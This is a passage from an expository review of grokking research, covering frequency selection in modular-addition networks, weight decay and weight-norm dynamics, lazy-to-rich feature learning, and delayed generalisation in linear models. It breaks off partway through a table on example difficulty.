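### Which frequencies a network ends up using

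Varma and colleagues note that the key frequencies are typically those that are strongest in the random initial weights. In the unreviewed preprint *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how this selection works within a single neuron. They trained a simpler network, without attention, on addition modulo 23.

A neuron's initial weights are a random mixture of all 11 frequencies for this modulus. Each frequency appears as one wave in the neuron's input weights and another in its output weights. Each wave has a size and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted along its axis. In a trained neuron, only one frequency remains, and its output phase is twice its input phase. During training, all the frequencies grow at once, and each grows faster the closer its phases are to this alignment. A frequency that starts out large and well aligned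 soon grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues proved this for a network whose hidden units square their inputs, early in training and with small initial weights. In their experiments, networks with ReLU units also ended up with one frequency per neuron.

This explains the choice within each neuron, but not why Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on only five of 56 frequencies. When He and colleagues trained their network on the whole table, its 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. The training method can also affect how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a preprint about the effect of the learning rule, compares two networks trained on addition modulo 31. Both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its reliance over more of them.

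He and colleagues also followed their network through a grokking run with 75 per cent of the table as training data and strong weight decay. Test accuracy first fell from 5 per cent, about the level of guessing, to zero, while the network fitted pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, at the expense of pairs that appeared in only one order. It fitted the one-order pairs later. Because the network adds the encodings of its two inputs, it gives the same answer for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, so by the end of memorisation it was right on every held-out pair whose mirror image it had trained on. With this split, these make up roughly 70 per cent of held-out pairs. The network still got all the remaining pairs wrong, so the delay in this run applies only to them.

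The run also complicates the account in which the memorising and general circuits are separate. According to He and colleagues, the memorising solution is a distorted version of the final one, in which all the frequencies in a neuron are growing at different rates. Weight decay then prunes the weaker ones. On this view, the general algorithm develops from the memorising solution rather than alongside it. In this run, the weight norm was still rising while test loss fell steeply, and weight decay became the dominant force only around step 10,000. In the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the weights had been shrinking since the end of memorisation. A falling weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign, across different networks, that a general circuit is forming.

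### Evidence from other tasks

The same sequence of changes may occur in other tasks, but the evidence is thinner. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers, continue repeated sequences and pick out a particular symbol from a sequence. All three tasks produced grokking when the training set had only 512 to 700 examples, and none did when the network received fresh examples at every step. These experiments confirm that limited data matters, but the researchers did not measure restricted and excluded loss in them. Varma and colleagues cite two studies that looked inside networks trained on other tasks. Chughtai and colleagues extended the trigonometric analysis to other group operations. Merrill and colleagues studied an odd-or-even task like the one Pearce and colleagues used, and found that a small part of the network grows as the network generalises.

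It is even less clear whether the explanation applies to tasks without a single exact rule. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to reverse-engineer one small network, and their two measures apply only to the algorithm that network learned.

Varma and colleagues expect the contrast between circuits to be less sharp in realistic settings. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in how fast they develop and how efficient they are. Their account predicts a sudden jump only when there are no intermediate circuits between one that develops quickly but memorises inefficiently and one that develops slowly but generalises efficiently. Efficiency is also harder to define for a language model, because no single circuit fits all the training data.

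## Weight decay and the slow movement after the training data are fitted

When a network fits its training data, the loss is near zero and its gradient usually is too, so gradient descent alone would hardly change the weights any further. Weight decay keeps changing them. In its decoupled form, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, each update is

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × gradient

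where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. (Adam replaces the gradient with a rescaled version of it.) Early in training, the gradient term is large and quickly fits the data. Later it mostly repairs the damage that shrinking does to the fit, and the network drifts towards smaller weights that still give the right training answers. If these weights also give better answers on unseen data, the result is grokking.

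### How fast the weights shrink

If the gradient were zero, every step would multiply the weight norm by (1 − ηλ), and the norm would halve in about 0.693/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, this half-life is 693 steps at λ = 1 and 69,300 steps at λ = 0.01. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 can therefore make the slow part of training a hundred times longer without much effect on the fast part.

The weights of real networks shrink far more slowly than they would under weight decay alone. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1 when they repeated Nanda and colleagues' experiment on addition modulo 113. In the original run, 8,000 steps passed between the end of memorisation and the jump in test accuracy, which is more than eleven half-lives. Decay alone would have made the weights about 3,000 times smaller over that period, and the network would have given all 113 answers nearly the same probability. In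 the repeat run, the weight norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and then fell below its initial value as the network generalised.

The gradient slows the decay. Smaller weights give smaller scores, which raise the training loss, and the gradient then grows until it offsets the decay. With cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, so the gradient always pushes somewhat toward larger weights. Decay is unopposed only for combinations of weights that can change without affecting the training outputs.

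Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this with a model that has two weights. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example exactly, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers. The table shows how the model changes from its starting point when λ is very small. The last column gives the mean squared error for new inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

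| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Weight norm | Answer to 1 + 1 | Error on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 4 |
| End of the fast phase | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |
| End of the slow phase | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so its gradient always changes both weights by the same amount. The fast phase raises the sum from 0 to 2 and leaves the difference between the weights at 2. Weight decay then shrinks this difference as fast as it would with no gradient, while the gradient holds the sum in place. The norm cannot fall below 1.41 without worsening the fit, so it never halves, even though the difference keeps halving. In Musat's runs, the training loss became very low within about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred.

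Stronger weight decay shortens the slow phase but leaves a larger error. If training minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared norm, both weights end at 2/(2 + λ). At λ = 0.01, the model's final answer to 1 + 1 is 1.99, and at λ = 0.2 it is 1.82.

### Training loss as an L, test loss as a U

To isolate the effect of the weight norm in larger networks, Liu and colleagues held it fixed during training by rescaling the weights after every step. They repeated this at different norms and recorded the final training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is shaped like an L. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, and stays near zero above a certain norm. The test loss is shaped like a U and is lowest at a moderate norm. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the LU mechanism.

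To the right of the lowest point, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict badly. A network that starts there soon reaches a nearby solution that fits, and the gradient vanishes. Weight decay then gradually brings the norm down. If nothing opposes the decay, this takes

ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps

where w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at the bottom of the U. A network that starts at nine times w_c would need about 2,200 steps with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, or 22,000 with λ = 0.1. Doubling the starting norm adds only one half-life, but halving λ doubles the whole delay.

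Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network with random weights. The network generalised quickly at every strength of decay when its starting weights were half the standard size. When they were twice the standard size, it failed to generalise without decay, generalised late with weak decay, and generalised sooner with strong decay. With these larger weights, the time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay strength λ, while the time to reach 95 per cent training accuracy did not depend on it.

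In the transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the inverse relation between λ and the time to generalisation held as each varied roughly a hundredfold. Networks from some random starting points consistently took longer to generalise than others, but the relation fitted each one. On MNIST, with starting weights nine times the standard size, the relation held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to implicit regularisation, a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training method.

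The shapes of the curves also explain why the delay tends to disappear with more data. On the full set of film reviews, training loss and test loss were both U-shaped, so there was no range of weight norms where the network fitted the training data perfectly but predicted the test data poorly. Starting with larger weights therefore could not produce grokking.

Networks trained on arithmetic show the delay even with standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues argue that the best weight norm depends on how the network encodes the numbers. For addition modulo p, the later layers must learn on the order of p² separate answers with a poor encoding, compared with about p with a good one, and this takes larger weights. A starting norm that suits the poor encoding is therefore too large for the good one. In a simplified model of this process, the weights shrink until the fit begins to suffer. The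 network then moves along the edge of the region where it still fits the training data, and the encoding improves as it moves.

The fixed-norm run in which Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay supports this account but also limits it. They held the norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value, so the network generalised without its norm falling. A suitable norm can evidently remove the delay, but correct answers come from changes in the relative sizes and signs of the weights. The same is true of the two-weight model, whose norm is 1.41 both before it has learned anything and after it has learned to add.

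### Norm minimisation on the zero-loss set

Many sets of weights usually fit the training data with zero loss, and the LU mechanism does not specify which of them a network passes through as its norm falls. Two papers from 2025 independently derived this path. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that training splits into two phases as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until they reach a solution where the gradient vanishes. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the set of such solutions in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Without decay, the network would stay at the first solution, but any positive λ eventually moves it unless that solution already has the smallest norm in its neighbourhood.

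Musat reached nearly the same result by a different proof, in three steps. First, training never increases the sum of the loss and the penalty on the weights, so after the loss reaches zero, it can rise by no more than the penalty has fallen. A small enough λ therefore keeps the network as close to the zero-loss set as one likes. Second, for almost every dataset, this set is smooth, without corners or crossings. Third, close to a smooth zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. The gradient can push the weights back onto the set but hardly moves them along it, so weight decay alone determines how they move along it.

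This is a stronger claim than that the norm falls. There are many ways to reduce the norm while keeping the fit, and the theorem picks out the steepest. But it applies only under idealised conditions:

- The loss is the squared error. Musat's proof does not cover cross-entropy.
- The learning rate and λ are both infinitesimally small.
- The network already fits its training data perfectly, and it has at least as many weights as there are training outputs to match.
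- The network's output changes smoothly with its weights, which rules out ReLU units.

Boursier and colleagues also exclude classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly. Without weight decay, the weights in these tasks grow indefinitely, so the first phase never converges.

To test the prediction, Musat trained five small ReLU networks on addition modulo 11 with squared error. He measured the angle between their updates and the estimated direction of steepest norm reduction, and the angle was smallest while test loss was falling. This is useful evidence because the proof does not cover ReLU networks, but the networks were tiny and the test set contained only seven sums.

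Neither proof implies that a smaller norm improves predictions. Boursier and colleagues say so, and they use examples to show the connection. In one, a model trained by gradient descent had to fill in a 20-by-20 table from half of its entries. The table had rank 3, which means that every row is a combination of the same three patterns. The model represented the table as the product of two matrices and could use up to ten patterns. It soon matched the known entries, but with far more than three patterns. Much later, weight decay removed all but three, and the model predicted the missing entries correctly.

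### A formula for the first layer

In modular addition, the most visible late change is in the first layer, which encodes the numbers and eventually arranges them in circles. Musat derived a formula for this change in a network with two layers. The derivation assumes that the second layer adapts so quickly that it always has the smallest weights that fit the training data, given the current first layer. The only remaining way to reduce the total norm is to change the first layer. If E is the matrix of first-layer weights, it moves in the direction

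ΔE = Xᵀ[(A Y Yᵀ A H) ⊙ σ′(XE)] − E

Here X contains the training inputs and Y the target outputs, with one row per example. H contains the outputs of the hidden units, A is the inverse of HHᵀ, and σ′ is 1 for each active ReLU unit and 0 for each inactive one. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The last term, −E, is ordinary shrinkage. The other term changes the encoding so that the second layer can fit the same data with smaller weights. A exists only if the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, which is uncommon outside small experiments.

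Musat simulated this formula for addition modulo 37 with 512 hidden units, from five random starting points. The simulation has no fast phase, because the assumption about the second layer makes the training loss zero from the start. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000. At Musat's step size, the shrinkage term alone would halve the encoding every 693 steps, so generalisation took about three half-lives. The encoding also developed circles like those found in trained networks, with different hidden units corresponding to different frequencies.

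The simulation therefore reproduces the delay and the final structure. Musat did not compare it step by step with a trained network, so it is not known how accurately the formula predicts the length of the delay or the path of the weights. The formula also leaves out the time the second layer needs to adapt in ordinary training. The simulation still isolates the slow process well, because the training loss never changes and so cannot explain the rise in test accuracy.

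### Generalisation without a falling norm

Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay, and later experiments tracked the weight norm in such runs. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular arithmetic without decay generalised while their norm rose continuously. The paper concludes that grokking does not require a falling norm, and also presents this as evidence against the circuit-efficiency account. At least one of these networks learned from the outputs of another network that had already grokked, which gave it more guidance than ordinary labels do. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), a preprint that argues the norm plays a causal role, cites similar observations by Golechha on MNIST and film reviews.

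These results refute the claim that the norm must fall, but they are weaker evidence against the efficiency account. In classification without weight decay, a network can lower its cross-entropy by making all its weights larger. Its norm can therefore keep rising even as it shifts to a solution that produces scores of a given size with a smaller norm. Testing the efficiency account would require measuring the norm relative to the size of the scores.

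In regression, where a network predicts quantities instead of classes, growing more confident does not lower the loss in this way. Boursier and colleagues believe that grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Liu and colleagues' molecule experiment, a regression task without weight decay, seems to be a counterexample. Slow feature learning is another possible explanation for delays without weight decay.

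Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with three penalties: the usual Euclidean norm; the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions with many zeros; and the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. All three produced grokking, and weakening any of them lengthened the delay. With the penalty on absolute weights, the Euclidean norm rose even as the network generalised.

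They also proved a general version of the two-phase result. Under certain conditions on the loss at the starting point, the network first fits the data and then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ) to minimise the penalty, where β is the penalty's strength. This late phase improves predictions only if the penalty favours the kind of solution the task requires.

In one experiment, a model had to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements, which are too few to determine the unknowns without further assumptions. With a weak penalty on absolute values, gradient descent first matched the measurements and much later found the five correct numbers. With weight decay and a large starting norm, the error on the unknowns also dropped late and abruptly as the norm fell, but it levelled off far from zero. Weight decay made all the numbers smaller without setting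 the superfluous ones to zero. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", a term from an earlier study by Levi and colleagues.

The same penalty can also have different effects in different models. When a model represents a table as a product of two matrices, as in Boursier and colleagues' example, the minimum sum of the two factors' squared norms is twice the nuclear norm of the table. Weight decay on the factors therefore favours low-rank tables, whereas weight decay on the table's individual entries does not. Notsawo and colleagues likewise found that deeper linear networks could recover sparse or low-rank solutions without an explicit penalty. Whether a small norm helps depends on what it implies about the function the network computes. Miller and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and treat the weight norm as one of several measures of a model's complexity.

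### Cause, clock or correlate

Weight decay is a cause of late generalisation in the runs that depend on it, since changing only the weight decay coefficient λ changes the delay. The evidence is weaker that the weight norm itself is a cause. Liu and colleagues showed that choosing the norm can create or nearly remove the delay, but two networks with the same norm can differ completely in what they have learned.

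The weight norm helps predict when a network will generalise only within similar runs. Kataria tracked the norm in 20 configurations of modular arithmetic, 14 of which had a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, and networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. Kataria conjectures that generalisation begins when the norm has dropped to between 30 and 50 per cent of its value at memorisation. The norm at memorisation did not predict the delay (rank correlation 0.06). This does not contradict the formula of Liu and colleagues, in which the delay depends on the starting norm only logarithmically, but 14 runs are too few to settle the point. The conjectured threshold cannot hold for every network, because in the run by He and colleagues the norm was still rising when test loss fell.

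Outside such comparisons, the norm can be uninformative. *Deep Grokking* (2024) describes two networks of the same depth, trained on different amounts of data, that generalised differently. Their norms followed almost the same smooth downward curve, with no visible sign of when either network improved. The preprint *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, in a control experiment with matched norms, a drop in spectral entropy was the better signal of approaching generalisation. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal signals spread over different directions.

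For practitioners who use weight decay, the product ηλ is more useful than the norm because it gives a rough scale for how long the slow phase may last. If a run stops after a small fraction of one half-life, weight decay has had little time to change the weights. A falling norm shows that weight decay is having an effect, but the network may still be moving towards a solution that predicts badly.

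## Delay caused by slow feature learning or slow directions in the data

Some networks generalise late even when trained without weight decay, so shrinking weights can't be the only cause of the delay. A network may first fit its data with the features it started with and learn better ones only gradually. Alternatively, gradient descent may make very slow progress along certain directions in the data, in which case even a linear model, which learns no features, can generalise late.

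### Lazy and rich training

A network's features are the quantities that its hidden units compute from the input. In lazy training, the features hardly change, and the network fits its data by recombining the ones that its random initial weights happen to provide. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. Training is lazy as long as the output f stays close to a linear function of the weights w:

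f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The empirical neural tangent kernel compares these gradients for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It stays nearly constant in lazy training and changes in rich training.

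Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking occurs when training starts lazy and later becomes rich. In the lazy phase, the network fits the training data as well as its initial features allow. If these features suit the task badly, test loss stays high until the network learns better ones. Grokking also requires a dataset large enough for the network to learn the task eventually, but not so large that test loss follows training loss from the start.

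They studied this in a very small network whose output is a scaled average over N hidden units:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The target function is ½(β · x)², which depends on the D-dimensional input x only through its component along a single direction β. Training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay and changes only the hidden weights wᵢ. The constant ε sets how strongly the hidden units respond to quadratic patterns, and therefore how well the initial features match the target.

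The output scale α controls how lazy the training is. At α = 100, the weights need to change only about a hundredth as much as at α = 1 to produce the same change in the output, so the network can fit its data before its features have changed noticeably. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early speed of training comparable across runs.

The delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss grew steadily as α increased, and disappeared when α was small. With a very large α, the features never adapted and test loss stayed high. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network could not rely on its initial features and had to learn better ones.

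Dataset size matters because a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic function of a D-dimensional input, while a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constant factors. Between these two sizes, lazy training (fixed features) predicts badly, but rich training (adapted features) can still succeed.

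The weight norm rose during these runs, and also when a two-layer network grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights produce grokking because they make training lazy. To test this, they repeated the MNIST experiment of Liu and colleagues with the same enlarged initial weights, and the delay disappeared when they lowered only the output scale α. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.15 almost removed the delay. The transformer runs used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so weight decay may also have affected the delay.

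The theory does not predict how long the lazy phase lasts or exactly how much data the network needs. The change from lazy to rich training may also be more gradual than the name implies. The preprint *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the internal representation improves slowly throughout training, while the output layer stays biased towards the training data until the representation is good enough.

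### The three stages of Li2

Kumar and colleagues explain when features change, but not which features emerge. *Li2* (Tian, 2026) addresses this for networks with one hidden layer and squared error. An earlier version was titled *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025). The name *Li2* refers to the lazy, independent and interactive stages of training.

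In the lazy stage, the output layer fits the labels using the hidden layer's random features. The hidden layer learns only from the gradient passed back through the output layer, which at first is mostly noise because the output weights are random. Once the output layer has fitted the data, this gradient carries information about the labels, but it is small because its size is proportional to the strength of weight decay.

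In the independent stage, each hidden unit learns on its own. Tian proved that its weights w climb an energy function,

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the training inputs, Y the labels with their averages subtracted, and σ the activation function of the unit. The energy is high when the unit's responses are closely related to the labels. The peaks of E are the features that emerge. For addition with an odd modulus and units that square their input, every peak is a single frequency, which agrees with the single-frequency neurons that He and colleagues found.

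In the interactive stage, units with similar responses push each other apart. Once the hidden layer has learned some of the features, the gradient moves the remaining units towards the missing features.

The theory also explains why networks need to train on a smaller share of a larger table. For addition modulo M, on the order of M log M of the M² pairs are enough to preserve the peaks. The experiments closely followed this rule. If weights can be complex numbers, 2M − 2 hidden units are enough to give every answer exactly. With M = 71, that is 140 units, compared with 5,041 if each unit stored one pair.

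With too little data, the highest peaks can correspond to memorised answers. When Tian trained networks on 20 per cent of the table for addition modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the general solution, but 0.005 led to one that did not generalise. A network can therefore memorise either by fitting the data with random features, which it may later replace, or by learning features that encode individual examples, in which case further training may not help.

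Li2 also uses weight decay, but gives it a different role than the norm-based account does. Here, weight decay keeps a useful gradient flowing to the hidden layer after the output layer has fit the data. In Tian's experiments on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 71, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and failed to grok without it. Tian calls weight decay sufficient but not necessary, because the hidden layer may also receive enough of this gradient while the output layer is still fitting the data, for example if fitting is slow or the initial learning rate is large.

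Tian's analysis does not cover the time between stages, so it cannot predict how long the delay lasts. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a larger output scale lengthened the delay, but Tian cites them as finding that it speeds up grokking.

### A slow direction in a linear model

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found delayed generalisation in a model with no features to learn. A linear student model learns to imitate a linear teacher model from randomly drawn inputs. By chance, a limited sample varies less in some directions than the full distribution does. An error in the student's weights along such a direction hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. The same error raises the loss more on new inputs, because they vary more in that direction.

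An example with two directions shows the effect. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second, while test inputs have variance 1 in both. The student's weights start with an error of 1 in each direction. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the variance in its direction:

training loss = ½(e₁² + 0.001e₂²)

test loss = ½(e₁² + e₂²)

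With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies e₁ by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 and e₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9999. After 50 steps, e₁ is about 0.005 and e₂ is still 0.995. The training loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0005, but the test loss has only halved, from 1 to 0.5. The training loss reaches 0.005 at step 23, but the test loss doesn't reach that value until e₂ falls to 0.1, which takes ln(0.1)/ln(0.9999), or about 23,000 steps.

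Accuracy here is the fraction of predictions that lie within 0.2 of the true value. If the inputs are normally distributed, the prediction errors are too, with a variance of twice the loss. The losses therefore determine the accuracies.

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 100% | 16% |
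| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.41 | 100% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 0.07 | 100% | 41% |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 100% | 86% |
| 23,025 | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 100% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

After the first 50 steps, the test loss halves about every 3,470 steps, with no qualitative change in the model. Yet test accuracy rises by about one percentage point between steps 50 and 1,000 and by almost 60 points between steps 10,000 and 30,000. On a plot with a logarithmic step axis, which is common in work on grokking, this looks like a plateau followed by a jump.

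The tolerance also changes the apparent length of the delay. At a tolerance of 0.2, training accuracy reaches 95 per cent at step 23, and test accuracy takes about 1,000 times as many steps to get there. At a tolerance of 0.02, training accuracy in the same run reaches 95 per cent at about step 11,500 and test accuracy at about step 46,000, only four times as many steps.

Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise in accuracy is an artefact of the measure, not a change from memorisation to understanding. They are right about the jump, but the delay is real. At step 50, the model predicts badly on new inputs by any reasonable measure, and it becomes good at the task only much later.

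### The ratio of dimensions to examples

In the full model of Levi and colleagues, the delay depends mainly on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When there are many dimensions and r is below 1, the smallest variance in the training data is close to (1 − √r)². It is 0.47 at r = 0.1 and only 0.003 at r = 0.9. For a learning rate η and a strict tolerance, the delay is approximately

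−ln(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

With η = 0.01, this formula gives delays of about 40 steps at r = 0.1, 700 at r = 0.5 and 56,000 at r = 0.9. In experiments with 1,000 dimensions, the measured delays agreed with the theory. If r is above 1, some directions do not vary in the training data, and without weight decay the model never learns them.

Levi and colleagues obtained similar results for a two-layer network with a non-linear activation function. Their model is not a general theory of grokking because, as they acknowledge, it does not reproduce a test loss that rises before it falls, or the special weight structures that other researchers have found in networks trained on arithmetic.

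A linear model can also show delayed accuracy when the experimenter sets no tolerance. The preprint *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a classifier that assigns an input x to one of two classes according to the sign of w · x + b. It assumes that the best boundary between the classes passes through the origin, so b should be zero. Early in training, all examples influence b. Later the loss depends almost entirely on the examples closest to the boundary, and if most of these belong to one class, they pull b away from zero.

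The boundary then lies at a distance of |b|/‖w‖ from the origin. The bias b settles at a fixed value, while ‖w‖ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the boundary moves back towards the origin slowly. Halving its distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The delay occurs without weight decay, and its length depends on how unevenly the closest examples are split between the classes.

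### Weak signals and the interpolation edge

The October 2026 preprint *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* combines slow learning of a useful feature with the effect of limited data. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, one core feature equal to εy, and d irrelevant features that are pure noise. The core feature always reveals the label, but a small signal strength ε makes it faint. The model predicts

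f(x) = uv × (core feature) + w · (irrelevant features)

The irrelevant features happen to correlate with the labels of the n training examples, so the weights w can quickly fit much of the training data. The core feature enters the model through a product of two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the model learns the core feature slowly while both are small.

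Let θ = εuv be the contribution of the core feature to the correct answer, which should end up at 1. Without weight decay, the time to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

T ≈ ln[θ_p(1 − θ₀) / (θ₀(1 − θ_p))] / (2ε(1 − d/n))

where θ₀ is the initial contribution and θ_p the contribution needed for that accuracy. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table applies the formula, and its extension to weight decay, to a target of 95 per cent.

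| Setting | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, d/n = 0.9, θ₀ = 0.01, no weight decay | 3,100 |
| The same with θ₀ = 0.001 | 4,250 |
| The same with ε = 0.02 | 1,550 |
| The same with d/n = 0.5 | 510 |
| The same with weight decay of 0.0001 | 3,900 |
| The same with weight decay of 0.001 | Never |

Reducing the initial contribution tenfold adds a fixed amount to the delay, while halving the signal strength doubles the delay. Weight decay also lengthens the delay, contrary to its effect in most arithmetic experiments, because it shrinks u and v as well as the irrelevant weights, and a faint feature needs large u and v. In this setting, the model never reaches 95 per cent if weight decay is above about 0.00017.

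The interpolation edge is where the number of irrelevant features approaches the number of examples, so noise alone can almost fit the training labels. With 400 examples, increasing the number of irrelevant features from 360 to 395 raises the estimated time from 3,100 to about 29,000. Predictions also take longer to improve as the core feature is learned. When θ reaches 0.9, test accuracy is only about 84 per cent, because the remaining weights on irrelevant features are still large. At d/n = 0.5, the same θ gives almost perfect accuracy.

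If there are more irrelevant features than training examples, the model can fit every training label using the irrelevant features alone. The core feature then hardly develops, and test accuracy stays near chance. These results agree with Power and colleagues' observation that delays are longest when a network has barely enough data. However, this model already has the core feature as a separate input and only has to amplify it, whereas a network on a real task usually has to discover such a feature.

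### Misleading frequencies

*A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (Zhou, Zhang and Xu, 2024) attributes the delay to the order in which networks learn frequencies. Networks with ordinary initial weights tend to learn slowly varying patterns first. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on 65 points from the curve sin 6x, 30 of them chosen where the curve nearly coincides with sin x or sin 3x. The network first learned a curve like sin x, which lowered the training loss but raised the test loss, and learned sin 6x later. The delay disappeared when the 65 points were evenly spaced, and it did not require weight decay. The experiments tracked the network's output but not its features, so slow feature learning may still have contributed.

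### Telling the causes apart

The timing of a jump is weak evidence of its cause. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, an unreviewed preprint, connect weight decay with the change from lazy to rich training. Weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training data exactly. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, if the kernel stays fixed, the fraction of the target that remains unfitted along one direction of the kernel is

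2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the effective strength of weight decay and Λ is the strength of the kernel in that direction. With λ = 0.01, about 2 per cent of the target remains unfitted where Λ is 1, but 67 per cent where Λ is 0.01. The largest errors therefore remain where the current features are weakest. Under further assumptions, these errors gradually strengthen the features that the task needs, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

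Pracher and colleagues confirmed this timing by training networks on modular addition with thousands of combinations of learning rate and weight decay. But they point out that others, including Xu and colleagues, derived the same dependence for linear models with fixed features, so the scaling law alone cannot show that a network has learned new features. Pracher and colleagues therefore also tracked the kernel, and found that it kept developing the frequencies needed for addition after training accuracy had levelled off.

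A classifier's accuracy can jump when its gradually changing scores cross a decision threshold, even if the network is learning features. A smooth test loss during the jump therefore doesn't show whether the features stayed fixed.

Changing the output scale is a more informative test. In a linear model that starts from the same predictions, multiplying the output by α and dividing the learning rate by α² leaves the predictions at every step unchanged, so the delay cannot change. In the networks of Kumar and colleagues, the same procedure created or removed the delay, which is good evidence that the speed of feature learning controlled it. This test does not show whether the new features amount to a general method. Nanda and colleagues investigated that for modular addition by identifying the algorithm inside the network and removing parts of it. Their results are far stronger evidence of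 a move away from memorisation than a late jump in accuracy.

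## Zig-zag learning paths of individual examples

The neural tangent kernel also helps to explain why a network's prediction for a mislabelled example can improve and then get worse. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the output for another. Ren and colleagues argue that early in training, steps on similar examples pull the prediction towards the true class. Once the network has learned those examples, steps on them have less effect, and steps on the mislabelled example itself pull the prediction towards the wrong label.

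### Artificial data with known class probabilities

To tell whether a prediction is approaching the truth, a researcher needs to know the true probability of each class. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so Ren and colleagues began with an artificial dataset. It has three classes, and each class k has a centre μₖ, which is a list of 30 numbers. To create an example, they picked a class at random, used it as the label and added normally distributed noise to its centre. The noise sometimes moves an example close to the centre of another class, and its label is then improbable. The true probability of class k for an input x is

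p*(k | x) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with sₖ = −‖x − μₖ‖² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The closer x lies to a centre, the more probable that class is.

An example's base difficulty is the Euclidean distance between these true probabilities and its label, written as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. In *Force Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, a set of slides about the thesis, Ren gives three examples labelled "plane". The last column of the table adds their base difficulty.

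| Picture | True probabilities (plane, ship, horse) | Base difficulty |
|---|---|---|
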